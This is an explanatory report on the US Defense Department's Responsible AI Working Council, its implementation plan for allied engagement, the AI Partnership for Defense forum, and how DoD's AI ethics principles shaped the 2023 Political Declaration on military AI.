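# The DoD Responsible AI Working Council and International Norms for Military AI

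## The Council and its plan for working with allies

The Responsible AI Working Council is a committee inside the US Department of Defense (DoD), which the government has also called the Department of War since 2025. Its members come from the military services and from the offices that buy, test, fund and oversee the department's technology. They coordinate what DoD calls Responsible AI, its approach to designing, developing, deploying and using artificial intelligence according to a set of ethical principles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense created the Council in May 2021. Its main product is a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which DoD issued in June 2022.

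The Council bears on international affairs because part of its plan concerns other countries. Since 2020 the United States has taken part in three international efforts on military AI: the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum of allied and partner defense ministries; the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023; and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. All three concern norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave and need not be law. A government can more easily persuade others to accept a norm if its own military has already written the norm down and begun to follow it. The Council's job was to help DoD do this.

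Diplomacy is the responsibility of the State Department and, for defense relations, the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (the DoD policy office). The Council did not conduct diplomacy, though people can easily credit it with those offices' work.

### The principles and the 2021 memo

DoD had its principles before it had the Council. The department consulted AI experts for more than a year, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing ‘responsible AI’*, and in February 2020 it adopted five AI Ethical Principles:

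- Responsible: people use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- Equitable: DoD takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system lasts.
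- Governable: DoD can detect unintended consequences and can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The principles cover all of the department's AI, from autonomous systems in combat to business software. DoD adopted them 15 months before the Council existed, so if a later international text repeats these five ideas, they came from the principles rather than from the Council.

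The Council's task was to help put the principles into practice. On May 26, 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks sent senior leaders a memo, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021), in which she reaffirmed the principles and set six "foundational tenets", or areas of work. Most concern DoD's own operations. Hicks wanted clear governance and accountability, training and testing that would give troops reason to trust AI, and a workforce that understood the subject. She also wanted DoD to consider Responsible AI when developing and buying AI products and when setting formal requirements for new systems.

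Hicks's Responsible AI Ecosystem tenet covers collaboration with universities, industry and other governments, "including cooperation with allies and coalition partners", and aims "to advance global norms grounded in shared values". The memo contains little else about norms. In her opening paragraph, Hicks also wrote that American leadership in military ethics and AI safety would encourage Responsible AI elsewhere and strengthen partnerships. This theory of leadership by example is reasonable as far as it goes, but Hicks gave no mechanism for it and named no forum or country.

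Hicks set up the Council in the same memo. She asked for representatives at the rank of colonel or Navy captain, or the civilian equivalent, from offices including the military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, the general counsel, the inspector general, the comptroller, the testing office and the DoD policy office. People at this level can speak for their offices but do not set foreign policy. The policy office handles autonomous weapons policy and defense relations with other countries, so its seat is the most obvious route by which the Council's thinking could have reached American diplomacy. The State Department had no seat, and the memo allowed for extra members only from other parts of DoD.

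The Council initially worked under the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then DoD's lead AI office. Hicks made JAIC the department's coordinator for Responsible AI and told its director to act through the Council. The Council's assignments, none of them diplomatic, came with deadlines. It had 150 days to write the final Pathway, with proposed actions, timelines and, where possible, metrics, and 120 days to recommend ways of building Responsible AI into DoD's purchasing. It had until October 1, 2021 to present a framework for finding and training specialists.

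### The Pathway and line of effort 5.3

The Council's deadline for the final Pathway was late October 2021, and Hicks signed the document in June 2022. By then the Council had a new parent organization, because DoD had closed JAIC earlier that year and given its role to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), a term for both the official and the official's staff. DefenseScoop reported that Diane Staheli, the CDAO's newly appointed Responsible AI chief, would steer the day-to-day implementation.

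The Pathway is a 47-page task list. It sets a goal for each of the six tenets and divides the work into lines of effort, which are numbered tasks assigned to particular DoD offices. There are 64 lines of effort, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The assigned offices also had to find the people and resources to carry out their tasks.

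Line of effort 5.3 falls under the ecosystem tenet and deals with allies and partners. It contains three tasks.

Task 5.3.1 of the Pathway is to engage international groupings, with an emphasis on interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to work together. The Pathway names NATO, the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia), and leaves room for others. It assigns the task to the DoD policy office, working with CDAO. Interoperability must mean something looser for the Quad, which lacks the standing military command and decades of common technical standards that NATO has.

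Task 5.3.2, assigned to CDAO, is to promote the AI Ethical Principles abroad through the AI Partnership for Defense and in bilateral and multilateral talks. CDAO has publicly accepted this role on its *Responsible AI* page, which lists "international partners and allies" among the groups with which the office is responsible for fostering Responsible AI.

Task 5.3.3 is to hold an international workshop on AI ethics, safety and trust, again under CDAO.

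The Council is responsible for none of the three. It drafts policy, coordinates between offices, and receives progress reports from the DoD components (the services, agencies and commands that carry out the work). In principle this gives it some leverage. If CDAO told partner ministries one thing about how to test AI and the policy office told NATO another, the Council would be the natural place to notice the conflict, because both offices have people on it. But noticing a conflict would give the Council much less influence than negotiating with a foreign government would.

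Writing the plan gave the Council some influence, since it could decide which forums to list and what officials should stress there. But much of line of effort 5.3 recorded work DoD was already doing. JAIC had started the Partnership in September 2020, eight months before Hicks created the Council. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a 2021 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), appeared while the Pathway was still in preparation. It described JAIC's efforts, including its work with allies, as already organized around Responsible AI. The Pathway made that work an official assignment with a named owner, which can help an activity survive a reorganization.

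### Two reasons for engaging allies

The Pathway gives two reasons for this engagement. First, the United States and its allies share democratic norms and should uphold them together in their use of AI. Second, militaries that develop and test AI in similar ways will find it easier to operate together. For example, an officer who receives a target recommendation from an ally's software needs some idea of how the ally tested it.

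The two reasons often support each other. *Shared Responsibility*, an essay in The National Interest on AI ethics in US-led coalitions, argues that shared values will help legitimize American-led operations only if the allies can act on those values together in battle. On this view, a coalition gains little from agreeing on principles unless its members are interoperable enough to apply them jointly.

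That argument works best for countries that already fight alongside the United States. It is weaker for other countries, where the two reasons can support different priorities. A norm gains strength as more states accept it, including states that Washington would never connect to its networks, while interoperability requires a small group of trusted partners who exchange data and test results. Officials with limited time will have to choose between the two at some point, and the wording of task 5.3.1 favors the small group.

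A second difficulty is that allies may not want the same rules. CSET treated learning how other countries handle these issues as the first step toward American leadership. That advice is sensible, because an ally with stricter limits than DoD's creates an awkward choice. American officials might press that ally to accept US systems as they are for the sake of joint operations, but they might do better to tighten their own limits if they want to strengthen the norm.

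CDAO's later work with NATO reflects both reasons. Its Responsible AI staff produced a toolkit that helps DoD personnel identify and reduce risks at each stage of an AI project. Breaking Defense reported that Matthew Johnson, who led the team, saw the toolkit partly as a soft-power tool for promoting American values on AI and drawing a contrast with China. Johnson told a conference that his team had developed a version jointly with NATO and matched it to NATO's principles of responsible use. This version can help member states assess AI in compatible ways, which serves the goal of interoperability, but it is not public, so governments outside the alliance can hardly adopt its practices.

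Johnson spoke at a Responsible AI in Defense conference that CDAO had convened. The conference resembles the workshop in task 5.3.3, but that does not establish that CDAO held it to complete the task. CDAO's staff carried out these activities, which are evidence that somebody acted on the Pathway's aims for allies, but much weaker evidence that the Council was involved.

### The Council's lapse

GAO found that the Council held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO linked the gap to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Officials at four DoD components told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during the pause.

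The Council has met since, but in its sixth year it still has no charter defining its responsibilities or how often it should meet. In the 2021 memo, Hicks described the Council as an "initial" working body and asked its members to set out its future role in the Pathway, but the meetings still lapsed.

The pause had limited effect on the diplomacy. It began well over a year after the United States launched the Political Declaration, so it cannot have affected that text. It also did not necessarily stop the tasks under line of effort 5.3, since CDAO and the policy office were responsible for those. During those months, DoD did lose the regular meeting where the offices concerned could share information.

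Staffing may matter more for allies, because CDAO has a part in all three of the international tasks. In 2023 DoD authorized 10 posts for CDAO's Responsible AI Division. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three of them by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the division was being restructured. The division is also responsible for all of DoD, where officials knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Three people would probably struggle to do that and run an international program as well.

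CDAO has also lost standing. It originally reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but GAO noted that DoD placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025. The move puts another layer between the staff who run Responsible AI and the department's leadership.

CDAO's records showed that 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Pathway were incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed it. Press accounts of the audit give only the total, so they don't show whether the 29 include the tasks for allies. The number would be difficult to interpret even with a full list. Unlike holding a workshop, "engaging NATO" has no clear end point, so an office could reasonably mark it complete or incomplete in the same year.

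GAO also examined whether AI projects were applying the tenets. Between June and August 2025, mostly or entirely during the Council's pause, it surveyed 10 components about one AI project each. All 10 had taken at least one step on governance. Four respondents reported that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. GAO cautioned that 10 cases cannot represent the whole department. Even so, the answers could make it harder for DoD to lead by example, because an ally deciding whether to copy its rules will want to know how far DoD follows them.

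Part of the explanation may be that the tenets were never binding in the way a formal DoD instruction is. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," though one that signals what the department thinks its components should do. Since January 2026, those components have also had to follow a new AI strategy that puts speed first.

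GAO recommended that DoD give the Council a charter and address the Responsible AI Division's need for staff. DoD agreed by email to do both. A GAO representative told NPR that DoD had done neither as of October 22, 2026. DoD did not respond when NPR asked for a timeline.

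## The AI Partnership for Defense

The AI Partnership for Defense is a forum where ministries and armed forces compare how they are adopting AI. It already had its members and purpose when the Council inherited it from JAIC. The Council's main contribution was task 5.3.2 of the Pathway, which assigned CDAO to promote the AI Ethical Principles at the forum.

### How JAIC started the forum

Thirteen countries took part in the first meeting, which JAIC held online on September 15 and 16, 2020: the United States, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Breaking Defense reported that these were the countries that had responded most enthusiastically to JAIC's outreach, which helps explain the unusual mix. The group included NATO members, American allies in Asia and the Pacific, and three countries that had no mutual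 defense treaty with the United States at the time (Israel, Finland and Sweden). Mark Beall, JAIC's head of strategy and policy, said that to his knowledge nobody had brought these countries together as a group before.

The members spent the two days discussing how to define ethical principles for military AI and how to build them into the development process. JAIC also wanted the forum to lead to frameworks and tools for sharing data between countries, developing AI cooperatively and strengthening interoperability, and to give members a place to exchange policy ideas (JAIC, 2020). Beall expected policy to come first and technical cooperation later, and his own goal was a framework for pooling data and working together on algorithms.

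Beall also insisted that the forum was "not about countering anybody" and said he would welcome responsible AI from America's competitors. Opinio Juris' *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction* (2020) instead interpreted it as an effort to keep the American lead over China and Russia in military AI. A later JAIC statement, *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021), gives that reading some support, since it cited "an era of great power competition" as a reason for allies to work more closely. Still, the two accounts are compatible, because a group can help its members compete without being a formal bloc.

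### Eleven meetings

Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined the Partnership at its third meeting, bringing the membership to 16. Hicks praised the Partnership in JAIC's announcement, but the Council cannot have caused the expansion, because the meeting opened on May 26, 2021, the date of the memo in which she created the Council.

Beall had hoped to bring in more of the 40 to 50 friendly countries JAIC was in touch with. Four years later, the forum still had 16 members. It includes neither New Zealand nor India, so it does not fully cover the Five Eyes or the Quad, two of the groupings DoD was supposed to engage under the Pathway.

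After the opening session on ethics, JAIC turned to more practical subjects. The second meeting, in January 2021, covered data readiness, and the third covered recruiting, training and keeping a workforce that understands AI. Britain hosted the fourth, on AI governance, in October 2021. It was the first country outside the United States to host the forum, as the UK Ministry of Defence noted in *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum*. Canada hosted the fifth in March 2022. JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022) describes a two-day meeting, with scenario exercises, on how defense ministries can work with companies and universities.

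CDAO kept this practical agenda when it took over. It held the seventh meeting with Norway's defense ministry in June 2023, on data quality, with data ethics and data labeling among the topics. The ninth, in April 2024, was about acquisition and partnerships, according to CDAO (2024). Ethics became the main subject again at the tenth meeting, in October 2024, on putting Responsible AI into practice. The eleventh, in June 2025, was about choosing uses for AI and making them work. CDAO (2025) reported presentations on AI and mission autonomy and on putting prototypes to use.

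Stephanie Culberson, who led JAIC's international work, argued that interoperability requires "a shared ethical framework" as well as technical cooperation. DoD's own principles lend her argument some support. They call for auditable data sources and reliable systems, so even a session on data labeling has some bearing on them. But a ministry could use everything it learned about hiring or procurement without adopting any of the five principles. The list of subjects is better evidence that the members helped one another adopt AI than that DoD spread a norm.

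The Partnership also shows little sign of the Council. Five of its eleven meetings took place before Hicks signed the Pathway in June 2022. CDAO mentioned neither the Council nor the Pathway when it announced the seventh, ninth, tenth and eleventh meetings. The eleventh took place while the Council was not meeting, so the Partnership could evidently run without it.

### What the partners brought

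Some of DoD's partners had already developed their own views on the ethics of military AI. In 2021, CSET examined the public positions of six allies that belonged to the Partnership. France and Australia had set out the most detailed views, Britain and Canada had parts of an approach, and Germany and the Netherlands had published the least. CSET left out Japan and South Korea because they had issued no public views. These categories reflect only what governments had published, which may differ a good deal from what they had worked out in private.

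The United States was then the only country that had formally adopted ethical principles for military AI, but the allies already agreed with it on the basics. They wanted AI to comply with existing law and people to remain responsible for decisions. They also thought developers should look for ethical risks at the design stage and use technical safeguards throughout a system's life.

Some allies had gone further than DoD on practical methods. A technical report from Australia's defense department offered a checklist for ethical risks and a matrix for rating them. For high-risk projects, it added a plan in which the contractor would explain how it was handling legal and ethical problems. The report was not official policy, but the department was already trying out the tools. France planned to sort AI functions by how critical they were and to demand more safety, security and explainability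 from the critical ones. In 2021 DoD had principles but was still working out how to apply them, so it had good reason to learn from these allies.

The differences were fewer, but some could cause trouble between allies:

- **Sovereignty.** France wanted to be able to audit the algorithms and data in critical applications, including weapons, and its strategy objected to a Chinese and American "stranglehold" on AI. If an American supplier refused to open its model or data to inspection, France might have to treat the system as uncontrolled. DoD's principles also ask for auditable methods, but they do not treat dependence on foreign technology as an ethical problem.
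- **Civilian rules.** Australia's report borrowed the idea of "contestability" from civilian policy: people whom an AI system significantly affects should be able to challenge its use or its output. Canada's defense ministry had to follow the government's general rules on automated decisions. DoD's five principles contain no comparable right of challenge.
- **Who is in charge.** In Germany, the foreign ministry led on AI and international security, and a debate over autonomous weapons overshadowed other military uses of AI. A forum for defense ministries may therefore miss the German officials with the most say over norms.

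CSET warned that such differences could weaken a coalition in the field. An ally with stricter standards might hold back a system that others were willing to use, and its partners might feel that it was not taking its fair share of the danger. This is an argument for the Partnership, because it is better for ministries to discover a disagreement in a meeting than during an operation.

DoD and its partners also influenced each other, in some cases before the forum existed. Officials from close partner countries had joined meetings of an informal DoD working group while the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee, was drafting the principles that DoD later adopted. The Netherlands had sent an exchange officer to JAIC. Singapore had prepared its own preliminary principles in March 2021, two months before it joined the Partnership. Similar language in an American and an allied document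 is therefore weak evidence that the Partnership spread it, and even weaker evidence that the Council did.

### The October 2024 forum and task 5.3.3

The members first met in person on October 28, 2024, in Reston, Virginia, as part of CDAO's three-day Responsible AI in Defense Forum. CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) describes the meeting's panels, networking sessions and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a hypothetical situation.

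The wider forum was open only to invited guests, including people from government, industry and universities and visitors from NATO and Indo-Pacific countries. According to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024), the sessions covered the risks and opportunities of generative AI and DoD's approach to deploying autonomy responsibly. CDAO also demonstrated its Responsible AI Toolkit. The speakers included Paul Robards, the chief data integration officer of Australia's defense department.

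In a recorded speech to the forum, Hicks said that allies and partners were now using DoD's guidelines, toolkits and other resources on responsible use, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use* (2024). If they are, that would be closer to real influence than attending a meeting. But she did not say which allies were using them or what they had changed, and a ministry can consult a toolkit without altering its policy.

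The October forum in substance fulfilled task 5.3.3, which called for an international workshop on AI ethics, safety and trust. CDAO ran the forum, foreign officials attended and spoke, and much of the program concerned how to use AI safely and responsibly.

DoD does not draw this connection itself. Neither CDAO's account of the Partnership meeting nor DoD's account of Hicks's speech mentions the Pathway or its numbered tasks. The forum also took place 28 months after Hicks signed the plan, and CDAO had other reasons to hold it, including that it had a toolkit to present and that the Partnership had never met in person. The Council can fairly be credited with putting such a workshop on DoD's list of tasks, but perhaps not with the forum itself.

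### Practical exchange and its limits

The best argument for the Partnership is that it lets officials with similar jobs share what they have learned. Every ministry has to find staff, clean up its data and buy software from companies that may know little about defense, and none needs to solve all of these problems alone. The forum also includes countries outside NATO without requiring them to sign a treaty. The US National Security Commission on AI, which reported to Congress in 2021, called it "a critical vehicle" for cooperation on defense and security.

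CDAO credited the confidential setting in Reston with encouraging candid discussion. This is plausible, because CSET had found that some allies were reluctant to publish their views on such a controversial subject. Officials from those countries may well say things in a closed meeting that their governments would not put in writing.

The drawback is that outsiders can see very little of what the meetings achieve. JAIC and CDAO published the subjects, some of the speakers and a good deal of praise, most of it from American officials. Their announcements describe presentations, case studies and roundtables, but no shared dataset, jointly developed system or policy that a member changed because of the forum. Members may have produced such results in private, but the public evidence suggests that the Partnership has done much better at exchanging ideas than at the technical cooperation Beall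 had in mind.

The format also leaves each member free to choose its own approach to governance. In JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue*, its director, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, presented this as a strength, saying that no single approach suits everyone and that it was useful to hear what others were doing and adapt it. That is sensible for running a large organization, but it is a weak way to establish a norm because members make no public commitment that anyone could later hold them to.

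Membership also limits the forum. Most members are democracies with close ties to the United States, and they agreed on much of the subject before they met. They can refine a shared approach, which matters for interoperability, but they cannot show that it appeals to governments with different interests. Beall did not expect China or Russia to join any time soon.

The last publicly known meeting was on June 25, 2025, and no change in membership has become public since, but the forum has not necessarily ended. DoD renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in the fall of 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office said its existing partnerships would continue "uninterrupted", though it may have meant commercial partners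 as much as foreign ministries. The office has also removed details of its priorities and structure from its website, so a lack of announcements is now weaker evidence that the members have stopped meeting.

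## The 2023 Political Declaration and its debt to DoD policy

Governments that endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy publicly commit to carry out ten measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI, and to release "appropriate information" about their progress. Members of the Partnership never had to make a public commitment. The Declaration's commitments are political and add nothing to a state's obligations under international law.

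The State Department launched the Declaration on February 16, 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, but people in DoD helped write it. One was Shawn Steene, who advises the DoD policy office on autonomous weapons. He later wrote a commentary on the final text with Chris Jenks, who advises the Army's Judge Advocate General on the law of war and had no part in the drafting. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), they explain each measure and sometimes point to a related DoD policy. They also stress that the term "military AI capabilities" covers weapons as well as software for intelligence analysis, payroll and promotions.

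### From twelve statements to ten measures

The February version, an American text, contained twelve statements, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law, reports that the United States had announced no endorsing states by October 2023. American officials revised the text to win support, and the version with ten measures appeared in November.

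The list became shorter because negotiators removed a statement on nuclear weapons and moved a promise of further talks out of it. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) treats that promise as abandoned. But it appears among the commitments at the end of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

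The biggest loss was the nuclear statement, which would have committed states to keeping humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy. According to Depp, many of the other governments feared that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would legitimize the weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi later affirmed human control over nuclear use in November 2024, according to Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, and Congress wrote a version of this commitment into that year's defense bill.

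Three smaller deletions also matter:

- **Human judgment.** In February, states were to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of DoD's autonomous weapons policy. It had gone by November. At the UN, governments have argued for years over how to describe the human role in using force, which may explain why.
- **Publication.** States no longer had to publish their principles for military AI, only to adopt and implement them. The promise to release information on implementation makes up for part of this.
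- **Exports.** The February text would have had endorsing states discuss how to apply the practices to the AI they sell abroad.

Negotiators also added that states should consider how AI could help protect civilians and should train people to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily.

### Where the ten measures came from

DoD was open about its influence on the Declaration. According to Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, Sasha Baker, then DoD's under secretary for policy, said that the Declaration "builds on" the department's ethical principles and its policies on autonomy. Depp thought the first draft "essentially restated" principles from existing American policy documents.

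The origins of particular measures are harder to establish. Steene and Jenks trace only measure D directly to a DoD principle. For measures B, C and E, they cite a DoD document as an example or explanation, which is weaker evidence than naming it as the source. They name no DoD source for measures F through J, so the evidence for those links comes from comparing the texts.

| Measure | What states should do | Closest DoD text | Basis for the link |
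|---|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt and implement the principles | None in particular | None |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep AI use within international law | Directive 2311.01, on the law of war | The commentary cites it as the American practice |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence AI | Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons | The commentary cites it as an example |
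| D | Take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias | "Equitable" | The commentary names it as the source |
| E | Ensure that relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | "Responsible"; the Pathway | Similar wording for "responsible"; the commentary quotes the Pathway as an explanation |
| F | Make methods, data and documentation open to audit by their own defense personnel | "Traceable" | Nearly identical wording |
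| G | Train users and those who approve use to understand a system's limits | "Traceable" | Similar idea, looser wording |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them | "Reliable" and "governable" | Nearly identical wording |
| I | Test safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life | "Reliable" | Nearly identical wording |
| J | Put safeguards in place against failures | "Governable" | Nearly identical wording |

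The stated link between Measure D and DoD policy is complicated. DoD's principle is to take "deliberate steps" against unintended bias, and the February text used the same phrase. The November text instead uses NATO's phrase, "proactive steps". Depp sees the change as a sign that states should deal with bias before it appears. A simpler explanation may be that more than half of the endorsing states were European, and many had already accepted NATO's version. NATO's principles are very close to DoD's, so some American language may have reached the Declaration through NATO.

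The negotiations brought measure F closer to DoD's original wording. DoD's "traceable" principle calls for "transparent and auditable" methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation. The February text listed the same four things in the same order but required only that they be auditable. The November text restored "transparent" but limited the audience to a state's own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks explain that nobody outside a state's defense establishment gains a right to inspect anything. This does little for France, which wanted to audit critical systems, some of which it might buy from American companies. The deleted clause on exports would at least have raised the subject.

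Measures H and I each contain part of the "reliable" principle. Measure H includes the "explicit, well-defined uses", and Measure I includes the testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" over the whole life cycle. The rest of Measure H, on engineering systems to fulfill their intended functions, comes from the "governable" principle. Measure I also adds a requirement, absent from the 2020 principle, to check that systems that keep learning have not lost critical safety features.

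### Measure J in full

The 2020 "governable" principle commits DoD to design and engineer its AI to do what it is meant to do. DoD must be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and it must also be able to "disengage or deactivate" any system in use that starts behaving in ways nobody intended.

The February 2023 text repeated both phrases word for word and called on all states to design and engineer military AI with both abilities. It also called for "other appropriate safeguards" against serious failures, which states could borrow from ordinary military systems or civilian AI.

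The November text uses nearly the same vocabulary in a different order. States should now "implement appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures". The ability to detect unintended consequences and the ability to respond to unintended behavior are now examples of such safeguards, and switching a system off is only an example of how to respond.

This makes the commitment considerably more flexible. A munition that its operators cannot recall or disable after launch would have fallen short of the February text. Under measure J, a state with such a weapon could argue that thorough testing and strict limits on where it used the weapon were sufficient safeguards. Steene and Jenks allow for that argument, since they write that safeguards can operate during design and development as well as in operations, and should be stricter where a failure would be more serious. Their example is a space-launch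 vehicle that monitors itself and self-destructs if something goes wrong.

The flexibility is well justified because the Declaration also covers payroll software, for which an elaborate shutdown mechanism might be pointless. But it also shows that other governments accepted DoD's vocabulary and a looser version of its rule.

### Task 1.4.2 and the directive on autonomous weapons

Measure C is the most likely place to find the Council's influence, because the Pathway addressed the policy behind it, DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Task 1.4.2 was to update the directive to reflect the AI Ethical Principles.

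DoD's revised directive on autonomy in weapon systems replaced the November 2012 version. It took effect on January 25, 2023, seven months after Hicks signed the Pathway and three weeks before the State Department launched the Declaration. The policy office originated the revision and Hicks approved it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The directive grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version added paragraphs on the ethical principles, a flowchart for officials deciding whether a weapon could go ahead, and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. A DoD official called the update "a clarification, not a major change" (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023).

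According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the new version requires that weapon systems with AI be designed, developed, deployed and used in ways consistent with both the principles and the Pathway. This is an achievement for the Council because it gives the Pathway some formal force in one important area.

However, the part of the directive that resembles measure C is the requirement, cited by Steene and Jenks, that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. DoD had required such reviews since 2012, more than eight years before Hicks created the Council. The 2023 revision clarified which weapons needed review. DoD leaders also thought the old directive was due for some changes after a decade, so they might well have revised it without task 1.4.2.

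DoD's record on these reviews is also hard to judge. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that senior officials can waive them for "urgent military need", and that by 2019 no weapon was known to have gone through one. DoD may have built nothing that required a review. Either way, the United States was recommending a practice it had little public record of using.

Measure C also applies more broadly, to any high-consequence military AI, while the directive covers weapons and leaves out cyber systems. Michael Horowitz, who directed DoD's emerging capabilities policy office, said other policies governed cyber, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

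Little in the Declaration can be credited to the Council. Measures D, F, H, I and J follow DoD principles from 2020, and measure C resembles a DoD procedure from 2012. In their commentary, Steene and Jenks cite the Pathway only under measure E, quoting a passage about considering risks from the start of an AI project. They published the commentary after the Declaration's text was final, so the quotation is not evidence that the drafters worked from the Pathway. The phrase "appropriate care" in measure E was an older DoD phrase in any case.

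The Council could still have had some influence through the policy office, which held a seat on it, produced the directive, and employed at least one of the Declaration's drafters. But the office's own work would explain how DoD's language reached the State Department even if the Council had never existed.

### The March 2024 meeting

The United States brought the endorsing states together for the first time on March 19 and 20, 2024, outside Washington. The State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Forty-six of the countries, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration, and 14 attended as observers.

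Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* reported that the agenda "drew heavily" on DoD's approach, from the AI Ethical Principles to the Responsible AI Toolkit, which CDAO had put online the year before. CDAO's Matthew Johnson took delegates through it and answered their questions. He said afterward that allied governments liked that DoD shared its materials openly. He saw the task as turning general principles into tests, benchmarks and metrics, so that a military could show it was following the principles.

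The toolkit is better evidence of DoD's continuing influence than the Declaration's wording is, because DoD used it to show other governments how to apply the principles. But CDAO built and presented the toolkit, and nobody reported that the Council took part. Mallory Stewart, the State Department's assistant secretary for arms control, deterrence and stability, praised DoD for sharing "over a decade-long experience", which began well before the Council was formed.

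The countries set up three working groups, which between them covered every measure except A:

- **Assurance**, led by the United States and Bahrain, took the most technical measures: well-defined uses (H), testing (I) and safeguards (J).
- **Accountability**, led by Canada and Portugal, took appropriate care (E), auditable documentation (F) and training (G).
- **Oversight**, led by Austria alone, took legal reviews (B), senior oversight (C) and bias (D).

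The United States kept the three measures in which DoD's wording is most obvious. Madeline Mortelmans, DoD's acting assistant secretary for strategy, said this was where it had a "particular comparative advantage". She also said it had things to learn, especially from Ukraine's experience using AI and autonomy in war.

### Endorsing states

Support grew quickly after the revision. Vice President Harris announced the first group of just over 30 endorsing states on November 1, 2023. The number rose to 47 later that month and 54 by the March meeting. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, counted 58 at the end of 2024, the latest publicly available figure.

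The list of endorsing states is more varied than the Partnership's membership. The U.S. State Department (2023) included Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Morocco and Türkiye among the early endorsers, but not Russia, India, Israel or Pakistan. Wang, writing in the South China Morning Post, noted China's absence. Norway had not endorsed the Declaration by March 2024, although its defense ministry had held a Partnership meeting with CDAO nine months earlier. Israel also belongs to the Partnership. Evidently a government can be willing to discuss military AI with DoD in private but not to sign a public text.

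Depp argued that talking only to countries that already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm". By that standard, the African endorsements may matter more than those from NATO members. But the absence of China and Russia is a serious weakness, since their militaries' use of AI most worries the United States and its allies.

### The critics and the officials' reply

Arms control groups were disappointed from the start. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare objected that a state could endorse the principles and then "violate them with impunity". An official of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. Many governments wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which the United States had long resisted. The Declaration prohibits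 nothing, and a state could follow all ten measures while deploying a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own.

American officials replied that the Declaration was meant to change what militaries do. Mortelmans told Breaking Defense that it was "not just a piece of paper" but about "state practice" and building countries' ability to meet the standards. Stewart thought it useful for governments to discuss practical problems privately. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET, suggested in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* that the Declaration could lead toward a binding agreement.

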